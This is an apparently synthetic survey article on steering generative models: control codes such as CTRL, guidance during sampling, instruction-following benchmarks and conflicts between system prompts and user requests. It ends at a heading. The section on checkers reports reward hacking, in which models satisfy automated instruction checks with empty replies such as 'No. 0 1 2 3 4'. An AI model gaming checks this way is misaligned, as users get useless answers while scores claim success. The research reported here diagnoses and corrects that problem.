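# Controllability of generative models: how outputs are steered, how reliably, and how control is checked

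## What it means to control a generative model

A generative model produces text, images or other content by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Chatbots and image generators are familiar cases. Researchers use "controllability" to mean the degree to which a person can get the output they want from such a model and know that they have got it.

A clerk at a parcel company might ask a chatbot for a two-sentence formal apology to a customer whose parcel came late. The request specifies two properties of the text, its length and its formality. Researchers use the term *attribute* for a property of the output that a person wants more or less of. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), divides the field's tasks into hard control, over content and structure, and soft control, over qualities such as sentiment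 and style. The length requirement is hard control, and anybody can check it by counting the sentences. Formality falls under soft control. It comes in degrees, and readers will disagree about it.

### An output is one draw from a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers passed from one layer to the next are the model's activations. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), which describes these models as dynamical systems, presents the activations at a given layer as a table with T rows and d columns, where T is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of numbers in each list. After the last layer, the model computes a score for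 every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, C)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the reply and C is the control condition, in this case the clerk's instruction. Suppose the model gives "We" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word, "Please" 0.2 and "Sorry" 0.05. Most replies will then open with "We" and continue with something like "sincerely apologise". About one in twenty will open with "Sorry", and the rest of that reply will probably be chattier too, because each later draw depends on the tokens already chosen. The program can remove chance by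 always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems keep some randomness, so the same request can produce a different apology each time.

One good apology is thus weak evidence that the clerk controls the model. If each token in a forty-token reply had an independent 1% chance of slipping into informal language, about a third of replies would contain at least one slip, since 0.99^40 is roughly 0.67. Real slips are not independent, as the "Sorry" case shows, but the clerk still can't reliably judge from one reply how often the model slips.

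Many image generators work by diffusion instead. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, outlines a widely used version. During training, a program takes a picture and adds a little random noise to it, over and over, until only noise remains. Each step follows the rule

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

where xₜ is the picture after step t, ε is fresh noise and βₜ sets how much of it enters. A neural network learns to undo these steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the learned reversal until an image emerges. A language model never revises a token it has already drawn, while a diffusion model reworks the entire picture at every step. The result is still one draw, because different starting noise leads to a different picture. Left to itself the process would yield some plausible image or other. If the clerk wanted a picture of a printed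 apology card, the program would have to feed a description of the card into the reversal as an additional input.

The same definition, from Amo Alonso and Pavone, applies to both text and images. A generative model is a family of distributions p_θ(x), with learned parameters θ, that training has brought close to the data distribution. A user can sample from p_θ(x), or supply an input c and sample from p_θ(x | c). Controlling the model means making the outputs the user wants take up most of the probability in p_θ(x | c).

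### Why a generator raises a different question from a classifier

For a long time, most practical machine learning was used for recognition. A discriminative model learns P(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given an input X (*Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, 2026). For example, it might read a finished apology and give it one label, formal or informal. That label is right or wrong, and a person who doubts it will want to know why the model chose it, perhaps because the apology contains the word "oops".

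A generator asked to write the clerk's apology could produce thousands of acceptable texts, and many thousands more that are fluent and polite but useless to the clerk because they are too long at five sentences. There may be a good explanation for why the model wrote "regret" instead of "apologise", but it won't shorten the letter. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) uses the term "generative variability" to mean that one input can lead to many different outputs, some or all of which may satisfy the user. A later version of those principles, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024), lists variability among the issues that only generative applications raise.

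The way people instruct generative models also makes them harder to control. In a word processor, a user who wants to remove the third sentence deletes it by hand. With a generative model, the user describes the result and the model determines how to produce it. *On the usability of generative AI* (2025) describes this change as a reversal of the locus of control.

Writers on explainability use terms inconsistently, and some speak of "interpretability" or "transparency" instead. The international ISO/IEC specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" as the umbrella term and defines it as the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. *Generative AI Models* (2024) distinguishes global explainability, which makes a generative model or its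 components understandable, from local explainability, which shows why the model generated particular content.

Controlling a generative model means steering it toward an output that fits what someone wants. Controllability is the counterpart of explainability, which starts from an output and works back to the reasons for it.

Understanding a model and controlling it are separate abilities, and a person can have either one without the other. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers never fully characterised the jet engine by analysis. They measured a few important quantities while the engine ran and corrected them. The analogy is limited because engineers agree on how to measure pressure, while there is no agreed measure of formality in text. It still shows that control does not require complete understanding. Researchers dispute how much explanation helps with control in practice,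 and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes combining the two from the design stage.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports a survey about system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. Only 12.8% of participants wanted no influence over them, and 8.3% preferred to learn how the prompt is designed. Most of the others chose some form of control, though several did not want full control; one participant did not want to "act as a developer for the AI". These stated preferences do not show whether participants could use that control.

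### Three demands on control

Controlling a generative model can mean several things, and a model may be controllable in one sense but not in another. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenCtrl* that existing control methods rely on three unstated assumptions: that the wanted output can be reached at all, that it can be reached from any starting point, and that the result matches the request.

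An attribute value is reachable from a given starting point if some permitted input produces it. For the apology, this means that at least one prompt gets the model to reply with two formal sentences. If a chatbot's training made it always add "Let me know if you need anything else!", it would fail however the clerk phrased the request. Reachability is a weak requirement because the right prompt only has to exist, even if the clerk can't find it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between what a model can produce and what a user with a goal can get it to produce, and argues that many common metrics measure only the former.

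A model's starting point is whatever is already in its context when someone tries to control it. A clerk who wants an apology in two formal sentences may ask for it in an empty chat, after twenty messages of banter about football, or beneath a furious complaint written in capitals. Control theorists call that outcome controllable if it can be reached from all, or nearly all, of these starting points. This use of the word is narrower than the everyday one, and they define it exactly. A company that offers a chatbot to the public needs this stronger property because it doesn't choose how its customers begin.

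Calibration is how closely the value obtained matches the value requested. Suppose the clerk can ask for formality on a scale from 0 to 1. When the clerk asks for 0.9, the model returns a text at 0.6, but when the clerk asks it to write like a Victorian solicitor, it returns a text at 0.9. The model can reach 0.9 but is badly calibrated, so the clerk has to find out by trial and error which words produce which result. A simpler test of calibration is whether a clerk who asks for two, three and four sentences gets those numbers.

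Testing whether a model has been controlled requires a scorer, which measures the output. A scorer can be a counting rule, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, a one-line function that counts characters can score length, while a neural network trained to rate formality scores that property. The formal-or-informal classifier mentioned earlier can therefore serve as a scorer too, and its errors become errors in measuring control. Counting rules can also be wrong. For example, a rule that counts full stops will find three sentences in a two-sentence apology addressed to "Dr. Patel".

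A scorer also misses changes in any attribute it doesn't measure. Liang and colleagues ask that controlled text remain fluent, helpful and varied, and they illustrate a failure to do so with a reply to a gardener that is on topic but ungrammatical: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." A side effect is an unrequested change that comes with the control. For example, an apology could be formal and two sentences long, as requested, but so stiff that the customer takes offence.

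### Where one can intervene

There are four main points between training and a finished reply where people can steer the model. Developers can change the training data, by filtering the text the model learns from or training it further on chosen examples, to make formal apologies more likely. The clerk, or the company running the chatbot, can change the prompt by adding a plainer instruction or a sample letter to imitate. During sampling, a program can adjust the probabilities before each draw, making "Sorry" less likely and "sincerely" more likely. A program can also change the activations between two layers, pushing the model's internal computation towards patterns that accompany formal writing.

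The clerk can usually change only the prompt, because changing activations requires access to the inside of the model and changing the training data requires the means to train it. These options also differ in timing. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that no training procedure can list in advance every user, task and setting the model will meet, and that reliable behaviour therefore needs something that monitors the model as it runs and corrects it. They are arguing for a research programme, but the apology example supports their narrower point about training, since whoever trained the model did not know that this customer needed a two-sentence apology.

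Filtering training data to control a model can also make it less capable. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes a study in which filtering made a model less likely to generate harmful text but consistently worse on standard benchmarks. The paper calls the techniques of late 2023 "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" and concludes that none could guarantee the absence of an undesirable output. The tools have changed since then, but guarantees remain difficult because most interventions make unwanted outputs less likely without ruling them out. A program can ensure that the token "oops" never appears by setting its probability to zero, but no list of forbidden tokens can ensure that a text is formal.

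### The other meaning of control, in technical standards

Standards documents use "controllability" in a different sense. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, takes its definition from the general terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows an authorised human or another external agent, called the controller, to intervene in its functioning. The specification requires the system to present its states to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another. Much of the document concerns the transfer of control: who takes over, at which points of the interface, what resources the transfer uses, and what can go wrong during it.

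Suppose the parcel company lets its chatbot send apologies without a clerk. The chatbot is controllable in the standards' sense if a supervisor can see what it is doing, stop it and take over the conversation. It could still write five casual sentences whenever someone asked for two formal ones. A model that followed every request for length and tone exactly could also be used in a product that gives the supervisor no way to stop it.

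The two senses overlap. The same specification defines the verb "control" as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch, which is close to what the clerk does when asking for a shorter draft. It adds that controllability can be important for systems whose underlying techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. A draft amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) uses the word in exactly the clerk's sense when it notes that a prompt can include "controls on the output". Safety researchers use the word in another sense. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), "AI control" means limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims conflict with those of its developers.

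## Control codes, tags and instructions learned in training

The clerk's request for a formal apology works because the model learned in training which kinds of text tend to follow which words. The most direct way to teach such a link is to put a label, called a control code, in front of every training text. A user who later supplies one of these labels makes the kind of text that followed it in training more likely.

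### Labels taken from the sources of the text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described a language model in *CTRL*, also named CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They did not need to pay people to label their 140 gigabytes of training text, because each text's control code came from its source. English Wikipedia articles got the code Wikipedia, Amazon product reviews got Reviews, and stories from the Reddit forum r/nosleep got Horror. The model has more than 50 codes, according to Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*.

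A program cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single source, and added that source's code as the first token. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of the text x given the code c. This probability is the token-by-token product from the previous section, with the code as the control condition.

Training minimises the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c) over all tokens of all sequences, which means making each actual next token as probable as possible. The control code c appears in every term, so it can affect every word. A horror story and a product review may both open with "A knife", and a model that doesn't use the code will predict the third word badly. Nobody has to define horror, because the model learns whatever regularities distinguish texts with that label from the rest.

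A CTRL user types a code and, optionally, some opening words. The code Horror followed by "A knife" produced a scene with a scream and a spider. The code Reviews followed by the same words produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well". A second code can narrow the first. For example, a user can follow Reviews with "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0.

In CTRL's training data, each web page's address served as a control code, so a user could make up an address and get an article to match. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses announcing a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister, identical except for the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The codes moved the text to roughly the right period, but the 2007 article named the wrong prime minister, because its address carried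 a September date and Blair had left office that June.

### Running the codes backwards

Every source code in CTRL stands for one part of the training data, so the same model can be turned round to ask which code most probably goes with a given text. Bayes' rule supplies the ranking:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

A program runs the text through the model once under each code and multiplies the text's probability by p(c), the weight it gives that code in advance. Suppose a complaint about a landlord has a probability of 6 in a billion under the code Legal, 3 under Finance and 1 under Saving. With equal weights, the three codes get 60%, 30% and 10%. If the program instead weighted codes by their share of the training data, and Finance had ten times as much text as either of the others, Finance would get 81%. Keskar and colleagues found that weighting by data favoured the large sources too heavily,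 so they gave all codes equal weight. For the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", their ranking began with the forums r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/frugal.

The same model can thus be used for control, by generating text from a code, and for a form of explanation, by ranking codes for a given text. The explanation is fragile, since removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top-ranked code from r/unpopularopinion to r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking does not measure whether a statement is true.

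Salesforce went further in its announcement, claiming that CTRL can predict which part of the training data "most influenced" a text. Bayes' rule doesn't establish influence, because a high p(x | c) means only that the text resembles what the model learned to produce under that code. Showing influence would require retraining the model without the source and checking whether the output changed. The inversion has still proved useful for control, as in GeDi, a later method that uses control codes as classifiers to guide another model's sampling.

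### What a code changes and what comes with it

Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, distinguish conditions from constraints, which the field often conflates. A condition is a testable statement about the input, and a constraint is one about the output. A control code is a condition. Anyone can verify that the user typed "Rating: 5.0", but the model only samples from p(x | c), so a negative review will usually still have some probability.

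When asked for the capital of Australia, CTRL gave Canberra the highest probability but left some for Melbourne and Sydney. Keskar and colleagues therefore chose the most probable token almost every time, after lowering the scores of tokens that had already appeared to prevent repetition. The published samples thus show mostly the model's most probable tokens, and a user who samples more freely will see more of the less probable ones.

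A code also brings along whatever went with it in the data. Writing t for the topic of a text,

p(x | c) = Σₜ p(t | c) × p(x | t, c)

so a code can change the output through the second factor, how the model writes about a topic, or through the first, which topics it writes about at all. Five-star ratings in CTRL's data occurred only in Amazon reviews. When Keskar and colleagues typed the five-star code with no opening words, they got praise for a hair product, and the one-star code gave a complaint about a phone case. Two samples can't show that high ratings go with hair care in particular. That both are about things people buy online is no accident.

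*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL as a baseline, but CTRL lacked codes for some of the attributes being tested. For positive and negative continuations of openings such as "The lake", the closest option was a product review with a high or low rating. Of the seven topics tested, all but military and space matched some code.

The names of the codes can also mislead. Diet refers to r/keto, a forum about one low-carbohydrate diet, and Alone refers to r/childfree, whose members don't want children. *BOLD* (2021), a test of social bias in generated text, avoided this problem by running CTRL separately under the codes for Wikipedia and two Reddit forums and identifying the source of each code. A bias score for CTRL that didn't specify the code would have mixed encyclopedic text with forum posts.

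Developers can add control codes to an existing model without training it again from scratch. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) adapted CTRL to codes of several tokens, so that a user could specify what an argument should be about. The first argument generated was usually a very short phrase, apparently because the model tended to work the code itself into the opening.

### From source labels to ordinary language

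A text's source is only a rough guide to whether it has the qualities people want, and later work labeled those qualities directly. Korbak and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), used an automatic scorer to rate segments of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each. The model still learned from the toxic passages, but as examples of "bad" text. Supplying the "good" marker at generation cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. The models were small, and the labels could be no more accurate than the scorer.

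SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2023, used numerical scores for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. A model trained on human ratings predicted the scores for a much larger collection of replies, and the chatbot then learned to write replies conditioned on those scores. A user can ask for more humour by raising the humour score. Calibration, meaning how closely the reply's humour matches the requested score, depends partly on how accurately the rating model scored humour.

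Gao and colleagues revived source labels in 2025, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, they put web addresses before documents for most of training and dropped them for the last tenth so that the model would also work without them. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary training with a third less data. The addresses also offered some control over outputs, since putting Wikipedia's address before a prompt made harmful output less frequent.

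Instruction tuning, the further training of a model on instructions paired with suitable replies, made the largest change. The formula stays the same, but c is now a sentence. The clerk can ask for two formal sentences that mention the parcel number and avoid the word "unfortunately", even though nobody ever labelled that combination. However, users no longer have a list of codes like CTRL's, where they could look up what Diet meant. No table gives the source of "formal", and the Bayesian ranking no longer has a fixed set of sources to rank.

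Training can also teach a model to meet conditions that are not stated in the prompt. Liang and colleagues call it implicit control when a model keeps its output inoffensive without being told to, and explicit control when it follows a stated request. Only explicit control gives a tester an instruction to compare with the reply.

### How often models obey instructions that a program can check

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, was for some time the standard test of instruction following. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and a short program checks whether each reply complies. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), frontier models at the time of IFEval's release failed 20–40% of its formatting instructions. But by mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%.

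In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50%. A small open model, Tülu 3 8B, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

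The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new instructions for their difficulty. Their training experiments are better evidence. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than one trained on the tested range. Some of a model's apparent ability to follow instructions is therefore familiarity with particular requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, has since added the benchmark to the index it uses to rank models.

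Two tests from autumn 2026 measure how well models comply as instructions accumulate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, took IFBench's instructions, scattered one to three of them over conversations of four to ten user turns, and checked whether the final reply satisfied all of them. The test includes only tasks where GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every instruction in at least one of eight attempts. The requested output is therefore reachable, in the sense introduced earlier, for at least one strong model, so a failure can't be blamed on an impossible request.

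The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one instruction to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra instruction reduced it by about two fifths. If every instruction had an independent one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed less than 4% of the time, so successes evidently cluster in certain models and tasks. The share of individual instructions obeyed hardly changed as more were added, so the pass rate fell because models had more chances to miss one.

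Models followed instructions from the first turn as well as those from the last, so forgetting was not the problem either, although Xu and colleagues cite another test in which accuracy fell over 50 turns. Letting a model reason at length before replying helped more than making it bigger. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, rose from 22.3% to 37.6% with reasoning switched on, but its replies were several times as long. This also makes it harder to compare companies, because in the main results most of the open models ran without reasoning and the proprietary ones ran with it.

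*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. Each task is to write a document with a given outline while following instructions attached to particular sections, up to 80 in total. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, and its score fell only slightly as instructions were added, from 0.97 on the lightest set of short documents to 0.93 on the heaviest. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, fell from 0.71 to 0.47.

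Much of the disagreement between LIFT and ComplexIF comes from how they score. LIFT gives credit for each instruction followed, while ComplexIF gives credit only if all of them are followed. If a model followed each instruction 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all twenty instructions for a document only 44% of the time. Which score matters depends on how the output is used. Someone drafting a report can fix one wrong heading, but a program that reads the reply may reject all of it.

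The scope of an instruction mattered too. When Goldstein and colleagues removed the outline and applied the instructions to the whole reply, GPT-5.5's score dropped to 0.71, even though there were far fewer instructions. Kimi K3, an open model, still scored 0.84.

Image generators also have trouble following many instructions at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites ConceptMix, a 2024 test in which success fell from 83% with one requested concept to 8% with seven.

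### Obeying the instruction and ignoring the task

A checking program tests only for the conditions written into it, so a poor answer can pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model. One prompt asked for a substantive explanation and required the reply to include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full marks from IFBench's program. Three language models acting as judges rated that reply 2 out of 10 as an answer to the question. Without the added instruction, the model's answer had scored 9.33. Across the frontier models tested, those that satisfied more instructions tended to give worse answers.

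Developers now use programs that check whether a reply follows instructions as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This training can improve compliance while lowering the quality of replies. Pyatkin and colleagues used it to raise the IFBench score of a version of Tülu from 25.5% to 44.6%, but the model's score on a general test of chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One of their overtrained models answered a business problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords in bold. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of reward, its median reply shrank from 114 words to 18.

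Yoon and colleagues trace the fault to the rule that CTRL used in reverse. For a request x, an added instruction c and a reply y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is high when the reply obeys the instruction, and the second is high when the reply is a natural answer to the request. The checking program rewards only the first. Adding the second as a reward failed because the model learned to repeat phrases, which made its replies very probable. Yoon and colleagues instead gave a small bonus to replies whose probability lay between those of two replies from the untrained model, one produced with the instruction and one without it. Replies more probable than both earned no bonus.

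Across five setups with models of up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary training raised the share of instructions satisfied from 27% to 45% but cut answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The paper's own method reached only 35% but kept quality at 4.6. At least at this size, some of the apparent gain in control from ordinary training was a side effect that the scorer could not detect.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

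The parcel company's system prompt might tell the chatbot to keep every reply under 50 words, and a customer might then ask for at least 300. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models gave the developer's message precedence here. But the formula p(x | c) includes both instructions in the context c without ranking them, so the model has to learn in training which one to follow.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six models had learned to prioritize the system prompt when instructions conflict. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as English against French or all capitals against all lowercase. Each instruction in a pair was placed in the system prompt in turn, which produced 1,200 cases that a program could score. The models obeyed a single instruction 75–91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed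 the system prompt's instruction and not the other in only 10–46% of cases, averaged over several ways of wording and arranging the prompts.

GPT-4o scored 47% in the simplest setup and 64% when the system prompt added that the model must always follow this instruction. Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better than the 8B version. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. When both instructions came in the user's message, all six models were biased towards lowercase over capitals and towards at least ten sentences over fewer than five. On word count, Qwen2.5 7B was strongly biased towards replies under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B was biased towards replies over 300.

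These models all date from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be read as a description of current products. The experiment also shows some signs that training helps. When GPT-4o pointed out a conflict, it almost never went on to obey the user, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific training on priorities. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on some conflicts and tested it on others, the gains were uneven. Newer models still need to be tested on conflicting instructions, because a company can't tell from a model's 90% score on each of two instructions which one it will follow when they conflict.

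### Attributes that no program can check

All this evidence concerns the part of control that is easiest to measure. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many instructions people give in practice have no simple check, and that the instructions they test can look contrived as a result. Customers are more likely to want a reply that doesn't sound cold than one with a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

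Xu and colleagues tested such requests in the second half of ComplexIF, where language models judge matters like tone, persona and audience. The tested models satisfied 90.6% of these individual requirements, against 37.5% of those checked by a program. Tone may be easier to control than form, but these results don't establish that, because the two halves contain different requests and the judges' reliability is uncertain. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's share of fully passed tasks by 7 percentage points on average. Pairs of judges agreed on 94–96% of requirements, but two judges who each passed 90% at random would agree on 82%.

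The models ranked in nearly the same order under all three judges, so the test can support claims that one model follows such requests better than another. It is much weaker evidence that a particular apology was formal. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in this half, but it had also written the tasks, and the test included only tasks that it could pass.

Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't measure how close an output came to following an instruction. Replies of 51 and 500 words both fail a 50-word limit, though a program could at least report how far each one exceeds it. Gârbacea and Mei point out that measuring how fully an output satisfies a constraint is usually harder than deciding whether it does, and this applies to formality.

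For some instructions, the output doesn't show whether the model complied. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. A model can write the same summary after reading every file as after skimming two of them, so no program, model or person scoring only the text can distinguish the two cases.

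## Guidance during sampling, for text and images

A parcel company may want a language model to write formal apologies but be unable to retrain it. If the company can read the model's token probabilities, it can still use guidance, which means adjusting those probabilities before the model picks each token. Guidance also works on image generators, where a program adjusts each denoising step.

### Bayes' rule with an exponent

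Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule to rank control codes for a finished text. The same rule can turn an uncontrolled model into a controlled one. Let x be a candidate output and a the wanted attribute:

p(x | a) = p(x) × p(a | x) / p(a)

The existing model supplies p(x), and a classifier supplies p(a | x), the probability that the candidate has the attribute. The last term, p(a), is the same for every candidate, so the program can leave it out and rescale the results to sum to 1. Guidance adds an exponent w, which sets the strength of control:

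p_w(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)^w

Setting w = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting w = 1 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the apology has begun with "We" and only three tokens can follow. A classifier estimates how likely each token is to lead to a formal letter.

| Next token | Base probability | Classifier score | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feel | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
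| apologise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| regret | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

At w = 1 the three products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the fourth column. At w = 3 the classifier scores shrink to 0.008, 0.216 and 0.729, so "feel" becomes very unlikely. The average chance of a formal letter rises from 46% without guidance to 63% at w = 1 and 80% at w = 3.

Guidance reduces variety, though in this example only above w = 1. Two letters would continue with the same token 38% of the time without guidance, 35% at w = 1 and 55% at w = 3. As w grows further, every letter continues with "regret". This fits the mathematics, because if both models are accurate, w = 1 gives formal letters in the proportions in which the base model would write them. A higher w favours the text that the classifier scores highest, even if formal letters don't usually look like that.

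The company could also get the w = 1 result without changing any probabilities, by generating whole letters and keeping only the formal ones. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this can be very inefficient. If one letter in a thousand were formal, the program would need a thousand drafts on average for each success. Guidance is meant to produce a formal letter in one draft. If the classifier's scores are only 0 or 1, the same formula enforces a hard format constraint.

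### Four ways to get the attribute signal for text

Guiding text requires computing p(a | x) for an unfinished sentence with each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Four methods published between 2019 and 2021 solved this problem differently. Their tests mostly used versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the scores below don't describe current models.

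*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM) adjusts the language model's stored activations instead of scoring the candidates one by one. Its attribute model is either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier that takes the language model's activations as input. At each token, the program computes a gradient, the direction of change in the stored activations that would raise the attribute's probability fastest. It shifts the activations in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then draws the token. A second term keeps the altered probabilities close to the original ones, because otherwise the text soon turns into nonsense that still satisfies the classifier.

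Human raters found 11.1% of GPT-2's unguided texts on topic. Shifting the activations raised this to 46.9%, and also keeping the best of several samples raised it to 51.7%, with little loss of fluency. Sentiment was harder to control by shifting alone, which raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6% but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Keeping the best of several unguided samples reached 41.5% with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods reached 73.7%, so much of PPLM's control over sentiment came from selection.

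FUDGE follows Bayes' rule more closely. A classifier trained only on finished letters can judge little from the single word "We". Yang and Klein trained theirs on every possible beginning of each labelled text, giving each beginning the label of the whole text. The classifier learned to estimate from a beginning whether the finished text would have the attribute. In one test, the program had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it added "pretty" and then "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable.

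FUDGE met the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 further trained on the task and none for PPLM. Yang and Klein also tested a task close to the clerk's problem, translating informal Spanish conversation into more formal English. With a translation model already adapted to such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without reducing accuracy, measured by overlap with reference translations. Using a second model to rewrite the finished translations raised formality to 0.97 but cut accuracy by more than half. FUDGE's gain was small partly because Yang and Klein set w = 1. They do not guarantee that an output will have the attribute, because the classifier is approximate and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

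*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) guides a language model with a smaller one trained on two opposed control codes, such as positive and negative. Running the small model once under each code gives the probability of every possible next token under both, and Bayes' rule converts each pair of probabilities into a classifier score. An ordinary classifier would have to be run separately on each candidate token. Guiding GPT-2 XL this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM.

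Comparing two codes also removes some of the unwanted style and subject matter that came with CTRL's codes. Suppose a small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.03 under both the positive and the negative code. Because the probabilities are equal, the word gets a neutral score of 0.5. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.02 under the positive code and 0.002 under the negative one, its score is 0.91. Krause and colleagues had models write positive continuations of book chapters. Raters thought 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews when the film-review model wrote them itself, but only 2% did when it guided GPT-2 XL. The guided text was still more positive than unguided text.

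Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models, an "expert" trained on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite one. The program combines their scores for each token, before the conversion to probabilities, with those of the base model:

z̃ = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α the strength of control. The adjustment multiplies p(x) by (p⁺ / p⁻)^α. At α = 2, a token four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert has its probability cut to a sixteenth, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

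Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on detoxification, which means making a model less likely to produce insults, threats and other abusive text. They generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless openings and measured the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. DExperts cut this share from 52.0% to 12.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model, rose from 25.45 to 32.41, which suggests a modest loss of fluency. GeDi cut the share to 21.7% and had a perplexity of 60.03. PPLM, tested on a random tenth of the openings, hardly changed toxicity.

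Those percentages describe the worst of 25 continuations for each opening. If every continuation had the same independent risk, 52.0% would correspond to about 3% per continuation and 12.8% to about 0.5%. The risk surely varied between openings, but the calculation shows that most unguided continuations were harmless. Scores also depend heavily on the prompts. PPLM's developers had reported a fall from 63.6% to 4.6% on openings designed to provoke racist output.

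DExperts matched GeDi using an expert and anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text. Training took about three minutes on one GPU. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada through an API that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

### What detoxification did to other text

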